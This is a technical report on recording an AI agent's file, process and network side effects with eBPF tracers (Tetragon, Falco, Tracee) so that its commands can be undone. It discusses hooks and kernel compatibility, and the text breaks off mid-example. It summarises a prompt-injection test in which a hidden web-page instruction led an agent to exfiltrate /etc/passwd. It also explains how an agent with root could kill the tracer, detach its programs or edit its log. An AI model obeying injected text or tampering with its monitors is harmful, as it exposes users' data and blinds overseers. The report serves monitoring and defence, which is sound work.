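# Recording an AI agent's side effects on Linux with eBPF tracers: Tetragon, Falco and Tracee

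## What these tracers record, and what undoing an agent's command requires

An eBPF tracer monitors other programs from inside the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls files, processes and network connections. Its kernel part consists of small eBPF programs, which the kernel checks for safety and then runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process start or a file write. Tetragon, Falco and Tracee are open-source tracers that came out of security work on servers and containers. They also suit the newer job of recording what AI agents do. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop, for example by requesting a shell command, receiving the output and requesting another.

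A command's side effects are the changes it makes outside its own memory: a file altered, a process started, data sent. Anyone who wants to undo an agent's work needs a complete list of them. The agent's transcript, which holds the commands the model requested and the text they printed, does not supply one. Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a project running, and the agent runs `sh setup.sh`. The script ships with the project and contains this:

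```sh
#!/bin/sh
echo "port: 8080" > config.yaml                        # (a)
echo '{"theme": "dark"}' > settings.json.tmp           # (b)
mv settings.json.tmp settings.json
rm old.log                                             # (c)
chmod 644 deploy.key                                   # (d)
python3 -m http.server 8080 > /dev/null 2>&1 &         # (e)
curl -s -o /dev/null -d @config.yaml "$REGISTER_URL"   # (f)
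```

Step (a) overwrites `config.yaml` in place. Step (b) writes a temporary file and renames it over `settings.json`, a common way to replace a file so that no process reads a half-written version. Step (c) deletes `old.log`. Step (d) changes a private key's permission mode from 600, readable only by its owner, to 644, readable by every account on the machine. Step (e) starts a web server that keeps running after the script ends, and step (f) posts the new configuration to an outside service whose address is stored in an environment variable.

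If every step succeeds, nothing is printed, and the transcript holds only one command and an empty result. If the agent displayed the script before running it, the transcript would also include the script, but still not the value of `REGISTER_URL` or the earlier contents of `config.yaml`.

Falco's developers ran into the same limit with Prempti, an experimental add-on from May 2026 that intercepts a coding agent's tool calls and checks them against rules before they execute. The announcement from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco, gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious program, compiles it and runs it. Prempti receives `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but not what `./main` does when it runs. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a research tracer for agents, describes the same gap in agent frameworks such as LangChain, where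 a single shell command can escape the logger. Its tracer records at the kernel, because a process has to go through the kernel to access a file or the network, however many scripts and child processes separate it from the agent.

### Paths, inodes and file descriptors

A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file, write to it or connect to another machine. What a tracer can log about a file depends on how the call refers to it.

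People refer to files by path, such as `/home/dev/app/config.yaml`. The kernel represents each file as an inode, which holds the file's size, owner, mode and the location of its data. A directory maps names to inodes, so two names can map to the same inode (hard links), and a name can map to different inodes over time. When a process opens a path, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. Later reads and writes identify the file only by that number.

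In step (a) of the script, the shell opens `config.yaml`, points its own standard output (descriptor 1) at the file, and then calls write on descriptor 1. A log of bare write calls would show "1" instead of the file name. The tracer must either record the earlier open or look the file up in the kernel; in AgentSight, a user-space process translates descriptors to paths. If a tracer relies on recorded opens and misses one, it cannot name the file for the writes that follow from that open. The shell also opens the file with a flag that cuts it to zero length, so the old contents are gone before the first write.

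After step (b), the name `settings.json` points to a new inode, the one created as `settings.json.tmp`. The old inode has lost that name, and if it has no other, the kernel frees its data once no process holds it open. Both steps look to the developer like a change to the file, but (a) altered the existing inode, while (b) replaced it with another.

A tracer that matches files by path can also miss a change entirely. Tetragon's *Use Cases* documentation includes an example configuration that reports writes to `/etc/passwd` by matching the path. If a program writes to the same file through a hard link or a bind mount (a directory made visible at a second location), Tetragon generates no event, and the log contains no sign that anything is missing.

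### How an eBPF program turns an effect into a log line

Before eBPF, a tool usually needed a kernel module to observe activity from inside the kernel. A module runs with full kernel privileges, so an ordinary bug in it can crash the machine. Falco still offers one as an alternative to eBPF. With eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter, named for its origin in filtering network packets), the kernel checks the tool's code before running it.

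The tracer's daemon, a privileged background process in user space, passes a compiled eBPF program to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. The kernel's verifier then checks the paths that execution could take, and rejects the program unless it can show that the program will finish and will touch only memory it may use. To pass, eBPF programs have to stay small and simple. The release notes for Tetragon 1.7.0, for example, include a change that splits one filtering step solely to make room for more instructions. These limits are one reason tracers tend to copy a path and a byte count rather than a whole file.

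Once the program has passed, the daemon attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel where the program will run. Whenever a process reaches that point, the program runs immediately and can read which process is acting, which user it is running as, and what it is doing. Hooks differ in what information they expose and how well they keep working across kernel upgrades, so the choice of hook affects the whole record.

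eBPF programs keep their memory in maps, tables that sit in the kernel and that the daemon can also read and write. A map is what lets a tracer follow one agent among thousands of processes. Zheng and colleagues record each process that the agent starts, then each process that those processes start, and so build a family tree; programs at other hooks discard events from any process outside it.

The remaining events go to the daemon, usually through a ring buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory that the kernel side fills and the daemon empties. If the daemon falls behind and the buffer fills, new events are lost. The daemon adds context to each event it reads, such as a file name or a container name, and writes it to a log. In Falco, the `libscap` library reads the ring buffer, and the `libsinsp` library combines the events with its record of the machine's state and tests them against rules.

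Tracing slowed the agent only slightly in the one agent-specific measurement found for this report. Zheng and colleagues timed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, three runs each, with and without their tracer. The slowdown was 0.4% for compiling a repository, 3.4% for reading through one and 4.9% for writing code. Three runs per task is a small sample, and a tracer that recorded every file write on a busy machine would have more work to do.

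### Tetragon, Falco and Tracee

Tetragon began at Isovalent, which Cisco has since acquired (Cloud Native Now, *Isovalent Strengthens Cloud Native Security via Tetragon Enterprise Update*). It is now a CNCF sub-project under Cilium, a networking project. Its developers built it for security observation and enforcement, so it can stop an operation as well as report it. By default, it emits an event when a process executes a program and another when the process exits. Both events include the program's path, arguments, working directory, user, parent process and a unique identifier. The exit event also includes the status code.

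For `setup.sh`, that default would produce lines for `mv`, `rm`, `chmod`, `python3` and `curl`, each with its arguments, which is far more than the transcript holds. It would produce nothing for either `echo`, because the shell runs `echo` itself without starting a process, so the overwriting of `config.yaml` would leave no line of its own.

Tetragon records file and network events only if the user adds a TracingPolicy, a configuration that lists hooks and conditions. With the file policy from the Tetragon documentation, editing `/etc/passwd` in `vi` produces three read events, a write and a truncation. Each event includes the path and the type of access, but not the text that changed. Version 1.7.0 came out on April 29, 2026, according to GitPedia's *Tetragon*, and Chainguard's security advisory *CGA-xvff-8hmx-43ch* mentions a version 1.7.1.

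Falco started at Sysdig and is now a graduated CNCF project, the foundation's highest level of maturity. It tests a stream of system calls against its rules and normally outputs only an alert for each match, so events that match no rule leave no record. A stock installation might well produce no alerts while `setup.sh` runs, since deleting a log file in a project directory is not suspicious. Release 0.42.0 added a capture feature that saves recorded events to a file, which is closer to a record one could use to undo a command. The newest release on the Falco blog is 0.45.2. Guides written before 0.44.0 may be out of date, because that version removed Falco's older eBPF probe and its gRPC output (an interface for other programs).

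Team Nautilus, the research group at the security company Aqua Security, first built Tracee for its own use, to collect events in running containers. Aqua Security's *The Story of Tracee* dates the public release to September 2019. Version 0.5.0, in February 2021, added a rule engine for suspicious behaviour. Aqua Security describes the result as a tool for runtime security and forensics, which means reconstructing an incident after it happens.

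Forensics is the purpose closest to undo, and Tracee's design partly reflects it. Aqua Security presents both raw system calls and high-level detections as events, which a user can combine in one policy. Older versions of the documentation group events into named sets, including `default`, and users can request others by name, such as `syscalls` or `network_events`. Tracee has since moved to a new architecture, so old commands may no longer work as written. Version 0.23.2 dates from July 18, 2025, and the documentation has reached 0.24.

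### Why undo needs a stricter record than detection

Security monitoring succeeds if it raises an alarm, and one revealing event can be enough for that. In one test of AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the job of cloning a C repository and compiling it. The README pointed to a web page that contained a hidden instruction, and the agent then read `/etc/passwd` and sent it to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed those to a second language model, which judged the behaviour an attack. The model would very likely have reached the same judgement if AgentSight had lost a few dozen of the 521 events, as long as it had still recorded the read and the upload.

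Undoing a command requires a complete record of its changes. If a change is missing from the log, it stays in place while the developer believes it is gone, and other changes may be reversed incorrectly. For example, if a command renames a file from A to B and then to C, but the log lacks the first rename, reversing the second restores the name B instead of the original name, A.

If a tracer captures each event with probability 0.999, independently of the rest, the chance that it captures all of 521 events is 0.999⁵²¹, or about 59%. Using the same tracer, a detector that needs any one of five telltale events would miss all five about once in 10¹⁵ runs. Real losses cluster because buffers overflow during bursts, so neither figure is a forecast. But a capture rate that would satisfy a security team can still leave a large share of agent sessions impossible to reverse in full.

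Detection and undo also need different events. Prempti's default rules cover events such as access outside the project directory, reads of credentials and commands that pipe a download into a shell. Steps (a) to (c) of `setup.sh` all act on ordinary files inside the project directory, but they are the changes a developer would want to undo.

An undo record therefore has to identify each changed object by inode as well as name, preserve the order of changes, link each change to the agent's command, and have no undetected gaps. Reversal also requires a before-image, which is a copy of the file's contents and metadata from just before the change. None of the default outputs above includes one, so a log line showing that `rm` deleted `old.log` is not enough to restore the file.

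### What the agent must not be able to touch

Any use of such a record assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the kernel, the tracer or the log. Zheng and colleagues call the kernel boundary "tamper-proof", which is true for a process that runs as an ordinary user but too strong for one that can become root, the administrator account. Root can stop the daemon, detach its eBPF programs, edit the log or load a kernel module that alters what the hooks see. A successful kernel exploit has the same effect.

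A coding agent's commands run inside the user's session with the user's permissions, as CNCF notes in its Prempti announcement. On many development machines that user can run `sudo` without a password or control Docker, and either amounts to root. Prempti is easy to install because it needs no root privileges, but the agent can probably kill it because it runs as a service under the developer's own account. By contrast, Aqua Security's quick-start command runs Tracee as a privileged container that can see all the host's processes, and the agent needs to run separately with fewer privileges.

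Until version 1.7.0, Tetragon's packaged configuration for Kubernetes (a system for running containers across machines) put the daemon's control channel on a network port on the local machine, which ordinary local processes can usually connect to. Version 1.7.0 moved the channel to a socket file that is open to root users on the host.

A developer can test the assumption from the agent's own shell before relying on any log. `sudo -n true`, `docker ps` and `kill -0` with the daemon's process number should all fail, and so should appending a line to the log file. `kill -0` checks for permission to signal a process without disturbing it.

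## Choosing where to attach: kprobes, tracepoints and LSM hooks

In step (a) of `setup.sh`, the shell overwrites `config.yaml` with one short line. The kernel carries out that write through a chain of functions, and a tracer can attach an eBPF program at many points along it. An undo record needs both the details of the request and its result. A program near the start of the chain can read the request, but only a program near the end can read whether the write worked, and by then some details of the request may be gone.

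Tracepoints are hooks that kernel developers write into the source code at chosen places, such as the start and end of every system call, and keep largely stable between versions. A kprobe can attach to almost any kernel function by name and runs its program when the function starts, while a kretprobe runs its program when the function returns. Fentry and fexit are newer and do the same two jobs with less overhead. At an LSM hook, the kernel calls its Linux Security Modules, such as AppArmor, to decide whether to allow an operation, and an eBPF program can take part in that decision.

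### One write, from call to return

The shell has already opened `config.yaml` as descriptor 1. It now calls `write(1, buf, 11)`, where 11 is the number of bytes in `port: 8080` plus a newline, and `buf` is the address of that text in the shell's own memory. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, the kernel handles the call roughly in this order:

```text
write(1, buf, 11)
  sys_enter tracepoint            1, buf, 11
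  __x64_sys_write, ksys_write     finds the open file behind descriptor 1
    vfs_write starts              file, buf, 11, position in the file
      security_file_permission    file, "write"      (LSM hooks run here)
      filesystem code             copies the 11 bytes from buf
    vfs_write returns             11, or an error
  sys_exit tracepoint             11, or an error
```

A program on `sys_enter` runs before the kernel carries out the system call. It can read the three arguments and try to copy the text at `buf`, but it has only the descriptor number, 1, to identify the file.

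A tracer can attach to a tracepoint in two ways. A standard attachment gives the tracer's program the fields that the kernel lists in a format file under `/sys/kernel/tracing/events`. A raw attachment, or raw tracepoint, runs the program at the same place but gives it the kernel's own arguments. Tetragon's *Hook points* uses the example of `sched_process_exec`, the tracepoint for a program launch. A raw attachment there provides the kernel structure that describes the new program, from which Tetragon reads the path `/usr/bin/ls` and the permissions `rwxr-xr-x`. The raw attachment should also be slightly faster, because it skips a layer of the kernel's profiling code. Despite their name, the `raw_syscalls` tracepoints, which run on every system call, accept either kind of attachment.

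`__x64_sys_write` is the kernel function for the `write` system call, and a kprobe there gives no more information than the tracepoint. The function's name also depends on the processor; on ARM it is `__arm64_sys_write`. Tetragon accepts plain `sys_write` and adds the prefix itself, but the policy must set `syscall: true` because these functions receive their arguments in a different layout from ordinary kernel functions.

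The kernel then looks up descriptor 1. If nothing is open under that number, the call fails and `vfs_write` never runs. Otherwise `vfs_write` receives the kernel's file object, from which an eBPF program can read the path, inode number and device number. Aqua Security's *Uncover Malware Payload Executions Automatically with Tracee*, an older post, explains why Tracee's developers put a kprobe on this function instead of the system call. A tracer attached to system calls would have to follow every one that writes to files and match each descriptor to an earlier open. The kprobe on `vfs_write` avoids both, and the inode and device numbers together identify the file even if it has several hard links.

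A kprobe and an fentry program can both run at the start of `vfs_write`. For a kprobe, the kernel patches the function with a breakpoint or a jump, and the program has to find the arguments in the processor's registers. For fentry, the compiler leaves empty instructions at the start of each function. Engineering Everything with eBPF's *Fentry and Fexit* explains that the kernel overwrites these when a program attaches, so that the function first jumps to a BPF trampoline, a small piece of code that calls the program. The program then receives the function's arguments as typed values. Fentry needs Linux 5.5 or later.

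`vfs_write` next calls `security_file_permission`, which calls each security module in turn. Its arguments are the file object and a mask, in which 2 stands for write and 4 for read, but not the text or the byte count. An eBPF program attached to this LSM hook can refuse the write by returning an error. The first refusal stops the sequence, so if AppArmor comes earlier and refuses a write, the eBPF program doesn't run and can't record the attempt. The file `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` shows the order, and Tetragon's documentation suggests a setting that puts `bpf` last.

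The filesystem copies the 11 bytes and changes the file only at this point. It can still fail, for instance because the disk is full, or write fewer bytes than the shell requested.

A kretprobe on `vfs_write` reads the result, which is 11 or a negative error number. It cannot rely on the arguments, because the registers that held them may have been overwritten by then. An fexit program gets both the result and the arguments, which the trampoline saved at the start. The `sys_exit` tracepoint fires last. Its standard form provides only the result, while a program on the raw tracepoint also gets the call's saved registers and can read 1, `buf` and 11 again.

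Anyone with root access can observe a write that the kernel allows and that then fails. The device `/dev/full` accepts an open but fails every write as if the disk were full. The following command uses bpftrace, a scripting tool for eBPF, to put an fexit program on `vfs_write` (older versions of bpftrace call the hook `kretfunc`):

```sh
sudo bpftrace -e 'fexit:vmlinux:vfs_write /comm == "sh"/ {
  printf("%s asked=%d returned=%d\n",
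    str(args.file->f_path.dentry->d_name.name), args.count, retval); }'
```

If someone runs `sh -c 'echo hi > /dev/full'` in a second terminal, the output should include `full asked=3 returned=-28`, where 28 is the error number for "no space left on device". A log from `security_file_permission` would show the same write as allowed.

### Attempts and outcomes

An undo tool that relies on a log of attempts can destroy data. Suppose a folder contains `draft.txt` and `final.txt`, the agent runs `mv draft.txt final.txt`, and a security module that restricts the agent refuses the rename, leaving both files intact. If the log shows only that the rename started, the undo tool runs the inverse, `mv final.txt draft.txt`, with the developer's permissions and overwrites the draft.

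Renames also fail routinely. When the source and destination are on different filesystems, the kernel refuses the rename, so `mv` copies the file and deletes the original. A log of attempts would contain a rename that never happened, followed by the copy and the deletion.

A log that records only results can leave out what changed. For example, "Process 4312: write returned 11" doesn't identify the file. An fexit program can identify the file for a write, but fexit doesn't solve the problem for every operation, because the trampoline saves the address of a kernel object, not a copy of it. In step (b) of `setup.sh`, the kernel object for `settings.json.tmp` already has the name `settings.json` by the time the rename function returns, so an fexit program can no longer read the old name from it. In step (d), the mode in the inode of `deploy.key` changes from 600 to 644. The undo tool needs the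 old mode to restore the file, and a program that runs before the change can read it.

Recording reliably therefore takes two hooks. When the function starts, one program stores the old name, the old mode or the inode number in a map, keyed by the current thread's ID. When the function returns, a second program looks up that entry, adds the result and sends a single event. The thread ID works as a key because a thread handles one system call at a time.

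Tetragon instead pairs the two in its daemon. If a policy sets `return: true` on a kprobe, the kernel part sends one message for the start of the call and another for the return, and the daemon merges them. According to Tetragon's release notes, the metric `tetragon_generic_kprobe_merge_total` has counted these merges since version 1.7.0, with a status of `ok` or `error`. If the number of errors rises, some events in the log may be missing their start or return data.

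Newer kernels can also run a single program both when a function starts and when it returns, which is called a session. The first run can save values for the second in a small private store, the session cookie, and can also cancel the second run. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM describe sessions for kprobes and for uprobes, the equivalent hooks on functions in user-space programs, and list Tetragon and bpftrace among the tools that support them. Kernel developers have also worked on sessions for fentry and fexit.

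Some start events will have no matching return event. The process may have died during the call, or the return event may have been lost before it reached the log. The undo tool should mark such an operation as unresolved and inspect the file, since the operation may or may not have taken effect.

Writes are harder to pair with their results than renames are, because no single function handles every write and also returns its result. `vfs_write` handles ordinary writes, but a call that writes several buffers at once goes through `vfs_writev`, and io_uring, an interface for queuing many reads and writes, bypasses both. Tetragon's *Filename access* uses `security_file_permission` because all these routes pass through it. It adds `security_mmap_file`, which covers files changed through a memory mapping without a write call, and `security_path_truncate`, which covers calls that change a file's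 size. Hooks like these produce the fullest list of files that may have changed. Return hooks on `vfs_write` and related functions can then confirm many of the entries, and the rest require checking the file itself.

The permission check can allow a write that then fails. Tetragon's sample policy *filename_monitoring.yaml* puts a kprobe on `security_file_permission` and reports its return value. A 0 means only that the security modules allowed the access, and in the `/dev/full` test the function returns 0 although the write fails. At least one copy of this policy also contains the line `returnArgAction: "Post"`. Tetragon 1.7.0 rejects that value on a kprobe because earlier versions ignored it without warning.

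*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) divides hooks by whether an attached program can stop the operation. It classes LSM hooks as able to do so, and tracepoints and kprobes as able only to observe. This division suits enforcement but is somewhat too simple, since the introductory policy in Tetragon's *Concepts* uses a kprobe to kill any process that opens `/tmp/tetragon`. The paper also describes tracepoints as running after the event, which is true of `sys_exit` but not `sys_enter`. For an undo record, what matters is whether the program runs before or after the change.

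### Why a path read at system-call entry can be wrong

A system call passes small values, such as a file descriptor or a byte count, in the processor's registers. The kernel saves these on entry in memory the program can't access. A path is too long for a register, so a program opening a file passes the address of a string in its own memory, and the kernel copies the string before using it.

A tracer's program on `sys_enter` copies the path from user memory slightly before the kernel does. Other threads of the traced program can change that memory between the two copies, so the logged path may differ from the one the kernel used. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Isovalent's *File Monitoring with eBPF and Tetragon (Part 1)* recommends hooking a function that runs after the kernel has made its copy, because the traced program cannot alter kernel memory. Tetragon's *Tracing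 Policy* warns policy authors about the same class of bug.

Paths read at syscall entry can also be unreliable for ordinary programs. The string may be on a memory page that the kernel has not loaded yet, and most eBPF programs cannot wait for it to load, so the log may contain an empty path. A relative path such as `config.yaml` is ambiguous without the working directory, and a symbolic link has a different path from the file it points to. By the time the kernel has a file object, it has already read the string and resolved the path.

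A program passes a file descriptor number, such as 5, to a write call, but the process can later close that descriptor and reuse the number for another file. If the tracer's daemon looks up the number a moment after the write, it may find the wrong file.

Even at `vfs_write`, only the file's identity is fully reliable, because the text is still in the program's memory and the filesystem copies it later. Tetragon can include this text in an event, up to 4,096 bytes by default. If an undo tool needs to know what a file contained after a command, reading the file is safer than assembling the text from events.

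### How well hooks survive a kernel upgrade

System-call tracepoints are the most durable choice because Linux keeps existing system calls working for old programs. But the kernel also gains new calls, so a tracer that lists `open` and `openat` but not the newer `openat2` misses files opened with the new call.

Kprobes depend on internal function names, which kernel developers can change at any time. The compiler can also merge a small function into its caller, which leaves nothing for a kprobe to attach to. Fentry and fexit programs attach to the same functions and share these problems, but the kernel checks the types of the arguments when they load. If a type has changed, the program usually fails to load, whereas a kprobe program might keep reading the wrong register.

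LSM hooks change less often, but Linux 6.9 did rename `security_bpf_map_alloc` to `security_bpf_map_create`, according to Tetragon's 1.7.0 release notes. A tracer cannot attach to a name that no longer exists, so the user can notice the problem at startup.

The notes also mention a compatibility problem with `security_path_truncate` from Linux 6.2 onwards, which gives no such signal. Linux 6.2 added a separate function, `security_file_truncate`, for files that are already open. `security_path_truncate` still exists, so a kprobe on it attaches normally, but the function no longer runs when a shell empties a file with `>`. On those kernels, a policy that hooks only the old function misses the truncation in step (a), which erases the old contents of `config.yaml`.

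### Which hooks each tracer uses

Tetragon offers the widest choice of the three. Its default process events come from built-in programs, and a TracingPolicy can add kprobes with or without return values, tracepoints in standard or raw form, LSM hooks and uprobes. For example, a uprobe can record each line a person types into bash, but that uprobe would record nothing from `sh setup.sh` because the shell reads the script from a file.

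Tetragon 1.7.0 added an fentry sensor. Before that release, the project's enforcement code could use fentry but a TracingPolicy could not, according to notes from a Tetragon community call. The sensor has lower overhead than kprobes, according to daily.dev's *Tetragon 1.7*, a summary of Isovalent's announcement, but policies that block operations still need kprobes. That limit does not affect policies that only record events. In June 2026 the *Tracing Policy* overview still listed only kprobes, tracepoints and uprobes, so the release notes are the better guide to what current versions support.

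The kprobe in Tetragon's introductory policy is on `fd_install`, the function that enters a newly opened file in a process's descriptor table. The kernel calls `fd_install` only after the open has succeeded, so the kprobe records a successful open even though it runs at the start of the function. On its own, it would still not identify the write in step (a). A shell typically opens `config.yaml` as another descriptor, such as 3, and then uses the system call `dup2`, which does not go through `fd_install`, to make descriptor 1 point to the same file. The log would therefore link `config.yaml` to descriptor 3, although the write used descriptor 1. Tetragon can also record the three `dup` system calls, and its *Hook points* documentation has an example that groups them in one list.

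To find out which system calls matter before choosing hooks, a user can have Tetragon generate a list of every system call and attach a kprobe to each, with tracing limited to one program. This produces too much output for a permanent record, but it works well for studying a single command.

Falco gives users less control over hooks because they can choose which system calls to trace but not which kernel functions to hook. Its drivers, either a kernel module or the modern eBPF probe, collect events at the system-call boundary. The modern probe's main program runs on `sys_exit`, so its events include both the call's arguments and its result. *Kernel Events*, in Falco's 0.43 documentation, gives the event for `dup3`, a variant of `dup2`, as an example. It contains the result, the old descriptor, the new descriptor and the flags, which is the information a tracer needs to follow a shell's redirections.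 Paths that Falco reads from a call's arguments are still subject to the time-of-check problem.

By default, Falco traces only the system calls that its enabled rules need and those it uses to keep track of processes and files. It ignores `write` unless the user sets `base_syscalls.all: true`, which may slow the machine, according to the documentation. `falco -i` lists the events that Falco ignores by default.

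Tracee records both system calls and events inside the kernel. Aqua Security's *security file open* describes one of these kernel events. Tracee lists it in a set called `lsm_hooks`, but attaches a kernel probe to the function `security_file_open` and does not register as a security module. The event contains the path the kernel resolved, the path from the system call, the inode number, the device number and the file's change time. Together, the two paths show which name the agent's command used and which file the kernel opened. They often differ for harmless reasons, such as a symbolic link. The change time helps distinguish a new file from a deleted one, because a filesystem can reuse the deleted file's inode number.

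`security_file_open` runs once each time a file is opened, whether the program then writes to it many times or never. It does not run when a process writes to a file it inherited already open from its parent. Users who want an event for each write can add Tracee's events for `vfs_write` and `vfs_writev`.

### Matching hooks to an undo record

The table assumes that the tracer attaches kprobes and fentry programs to internal functions such as `vfs_write`, not to the system call's own function, where it would still have to read paths from the traced process's memory.

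| Hook type | Attempt or result | Argument reliability | Stability between kernels | Best use for an undo record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-call tracepoint, entry | Attempt | Numbers reliable; paths and text come from the program's memory | High | Recording the request as the program made it |
| System-call tracepoint, exit | Result | Standard form provides the result only | High | Confirming that a call succeeded |
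| Raw tracepoint | Depends on its place in the code | The kernel's own arguments; on `sys_exit`, also the saved registers | High for its location, lower for the structures it exposes | Arguments and result in one event; program launches |
| Kprobe | Usually attempt | Good for kernel objects | Low | Reading the old name, mode and inode before a change |
| Kretprobe | Result | Arguments lost unless a kprobe saved them | Low | Completing a kprobe's event |
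| Fentry | Usually attempt | Good for kernel objects, with type checks | Low, but a changed type usually stops the program from loading | Same as a kprobe, at lower cost |
| Fexit | Result | Arguments kept, but the objects may have changed | Same as fentry | Confirming a write together with the file's identity |
| LSM hook | Attempt, which may still fail | Good; reads kernel objects | Medium | Listing every file that may have changed |

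## Checking that the kernel supports the hooks

A policy written for `setup.sh` on a laptop may produce a shorter log on a server, even though the script makes the same changes on both machines. The cause may be that one of the internal kernel functions the policy hooks differs between the two kernels.

The arguments of `vfs_rename`, the function that carries out the rename in step (b), changed in Linux 5.12. Before then, it received the old and new names as separate arguments. Since then, it has received one pointer to a structure that holds all the arguments. A kprobe program written for 5.11 would still attach on 5.12, but it would read the second argument from a register where the kernel no longer puts anything meaningful, so the log would contain a rename with a wrong or empty name.

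The compiler can also inline only some of the calls to a small function, merging its code into those callers. A kprobe on the function then attaches normally but misses the inlined calls.

What the tracer can record also depends on the kernel. According to Tetragon's documentation, Tetragon retrieves full paths on Linux 5.3 and later, but stops after 256 path components on older kernels. From 5.4, a policy can raise the usual limit on how much written data it records to 327,360 bytes. Version 1.7.0 can also name the Unix socket a process connects to, such as Docker's control socket, but only on 5.11 and later, according to the release notes.

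### What BTF and CO-RE solve

To get a file's inode number, an eBPF program follows a pointer stored at a certain offset in the kernel's file structure. If that offset is 32 bytes on the machine where the developers compiled the program but 40 bytes on the user's machine, because the newer kernel there has an extra field, the program will read the wrong eight bytes.

BTF (BPF Type Format) is the kernel's description of its own data types, including the name, type and position of every field. With CO-RE (Compile Once – Run Everywhere), the compiler records the names of the fields the program reads. When the tracer's daemon loads the program, it looks up those names in the running kernel's BTF and corrects the field's offset from 32 to 40. One compiled tracer can therefore run on many kernels without a compiler or kernel source on each machine.

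Tetragon's *FAQ* gives `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux` as the standard location of this description. If the file is missing, Tetragon searches its own directory under `/var/lib/tetragon`, and the `--btf` option can point it to a copy from elsewhere. If it finds none, it does not start. Most large distributions now include BTF. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Verify eBPF BTF Support on Arch Linux ARM*, the stock Arch Linux ARM kernel lacks it and has to be recompiled, which takes 30 to 60 minutes on the device.

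CO-RE corrects the positions of fields inside structures. It cannot supply a function that the kernel no longer has or redirect a program when the kernel starts calling a different function for the same job. It also doesn't fix a kprobe that reads the wrong argument, as in the `vfs_rename` example, unless the tracer's developers included code for both versions. A program that needs a newer type of hook or map will not load on an older kernel.

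### Features and the kernels that introduced them

*BPF Features by Linux Kernel Version*, a list kept by the developers of the eBPF toolkit BCC, gives the kernel commit that added each feature. The dates below for fentry and BPF LSM match this list, and those for the ring buffer and the two kinds of storage match another copy, *kernel versions*. All the dates apply to 64-bit Intel and AMD machines.

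| Feature | First kernel | Use in an undo record |
|---|---|---|
| Fentry and fexit | 5.5 | Reading arguments with type checks; reading arguments and result together |
| BPF LSM | 5.7 | Attaching eBPF programs to LSM hooks directly |
| Ring buffer | 5.8 | Sending events from all processors through one buffer, in order |
| Sleepable programs | 5.10 | Waiting for a memory page to load, so that a path or text is not empty |
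| Path helper (`bpf_d_path`) | 5.10 | Turning a kernel path object into a full path, at a limited set of hooks |
| Inode storage | 5.10 | Attaching a label to a file's inode |
| Task storage | 5.11 | Attaching a label to a process or thread |
| `bpf_loop` | 5.17 | Repeating a step many times without exceeding the verifier's limits |
| Multi-kprobes | 5.18 | Attaching one program to many functions at once |

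ARM machines can need much newer kernels for the same features. SUSE's *Compatibility*, the requirements page for an eBPF enforcement tool, lists a minimum of Linux 5.8 on Intel and AMD but 6.4 on 64-bit ARM, probably because the kernel support that fentry and BPF LSM use to attach came later to ARM.

A tracer can sometimes work around a missing kernel feature, but its record becomes less reliable. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) describes a tracer for AI agents that labels each process the agent starts and each file those processes write. On newer kernels it keeps the labels in task and inode storage, and the kernel deletes each label along with its process or inode. On older kernels it keeps them in an ordinary map keyed by process number and must delete them itself. Linux reuses process numbers, so if the tracer misses a deletion, an unrelated process can inherit the agent's label.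 Both versions reconstructed the expected chain of events in all 30 runs on each of two machines. But both machines ran Linux 6.8, which supports task and inode storage, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the fallback performs on the older kernels it is meant for.

### Why the release number can mislead

Companies that maintain a distribution for many years often backport features from newer kernels, adding them without changing the kernel's release number. Every release of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 8 has a kernel numbered 4.18, but Retis, a network packet tracer, supports RHEL 8 only from release 8.6 because earlier releases lack features it needs. Tetragon's stated minimum is kernel 4.19, but its automated tests include RHEL 8.10.

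The table is therefore only a guide, and a test on the machine itself is better evidence. Supporting old kernels can also introduce bugs. Tetragon 1.7.0, for example, fixed a fallback for RHEL 7 that made the log wrong, not just incomplete, by writing a process's mount namespace (which determines the filesystems it can see) to the wrong field.

### Two hooks that changed

On kernels 6.2 and later, a kprobe on `security_path_truncate` alone misses the truncation in step (a). The patch from Noack (2022), in *[PATCH v10 01/11] security* moved two callers to a new function, `security_file_truncate`, so that security modules can treat `truncate` and `ftruncate` differently. These callers are the code that empties a file during an open and the system call `ftruncate`, which takes a file descriptor. The system call `truncate`, which takes a path, still uses `security_path_truncate`. Linus Torvalds's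 merge message describes the same split.

According to Tetragon's compatibility note, however, kprobes can no longer attach to `security_path_truncate` on 6.2 and later, perhaps because the compiler inlines it, and the entire policy then fails to load. The patch leaves the old function in place, with a caller in another source file, so an ordinary build should still contain it, but a build with optimisation across source files could well inline it. On 6.2 or later, the policy can therefore fail to load and record nothing on one machine, but load on another and miss only truncations of files that are already open.

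The note suggests replacing the old hook or listing both. Replacing it would lose truncations by path, which the old function still handles wherever it survives, so an undo record should list both:

```yaml
- call: "security_path_truncate"
  syscall: false
  args:
  - index: 0
    type: "path"
  ignore:
    callNotFound: true
- call: "security_file_truncate"
  syscall: false
  args:
  - index: 0
    type: "file"
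  ignore:
    callNotFound: true
```

The argument types differ because the new function receives an open file instead of a path. With `callNotFound: true`, Tetragon silently skips a missing function and loads the rest of the policy. This suits a policy that has to run on many kernels, but it also hides misspelled function names. On a single machine, leaving the option out is safer because a missing hook then produces an error.

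Linux 6.9 renamed `security_bpf_map_alloc` to `security_bpf_map_create` and gave it two more arguments (Nakryiko, 2024, *bpf,lsm*). The kernel calls this function when a process creates an eBPF map, so hooking it can reveal an agent that has gained root and is loading its own eBPF programs. The map is still the first argument, so a kprobe policy that reads only the map needs only the new name. The release also renamed the corresponding BPF LSM hook from `bpf_map_alloc_security` to `bpf_map_create`. A policy that uses either old name fails to load unless it ignores missing functions.

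### What the log looks like when a hook is missing

The sketch below shows the events Tetragon would record for `sh -c 'echo "port: 8080" > config.yaml'` under a policy that covers writes and truncations in the project directory.

```text
all hooks work          truncation hook missing    policy failed to load
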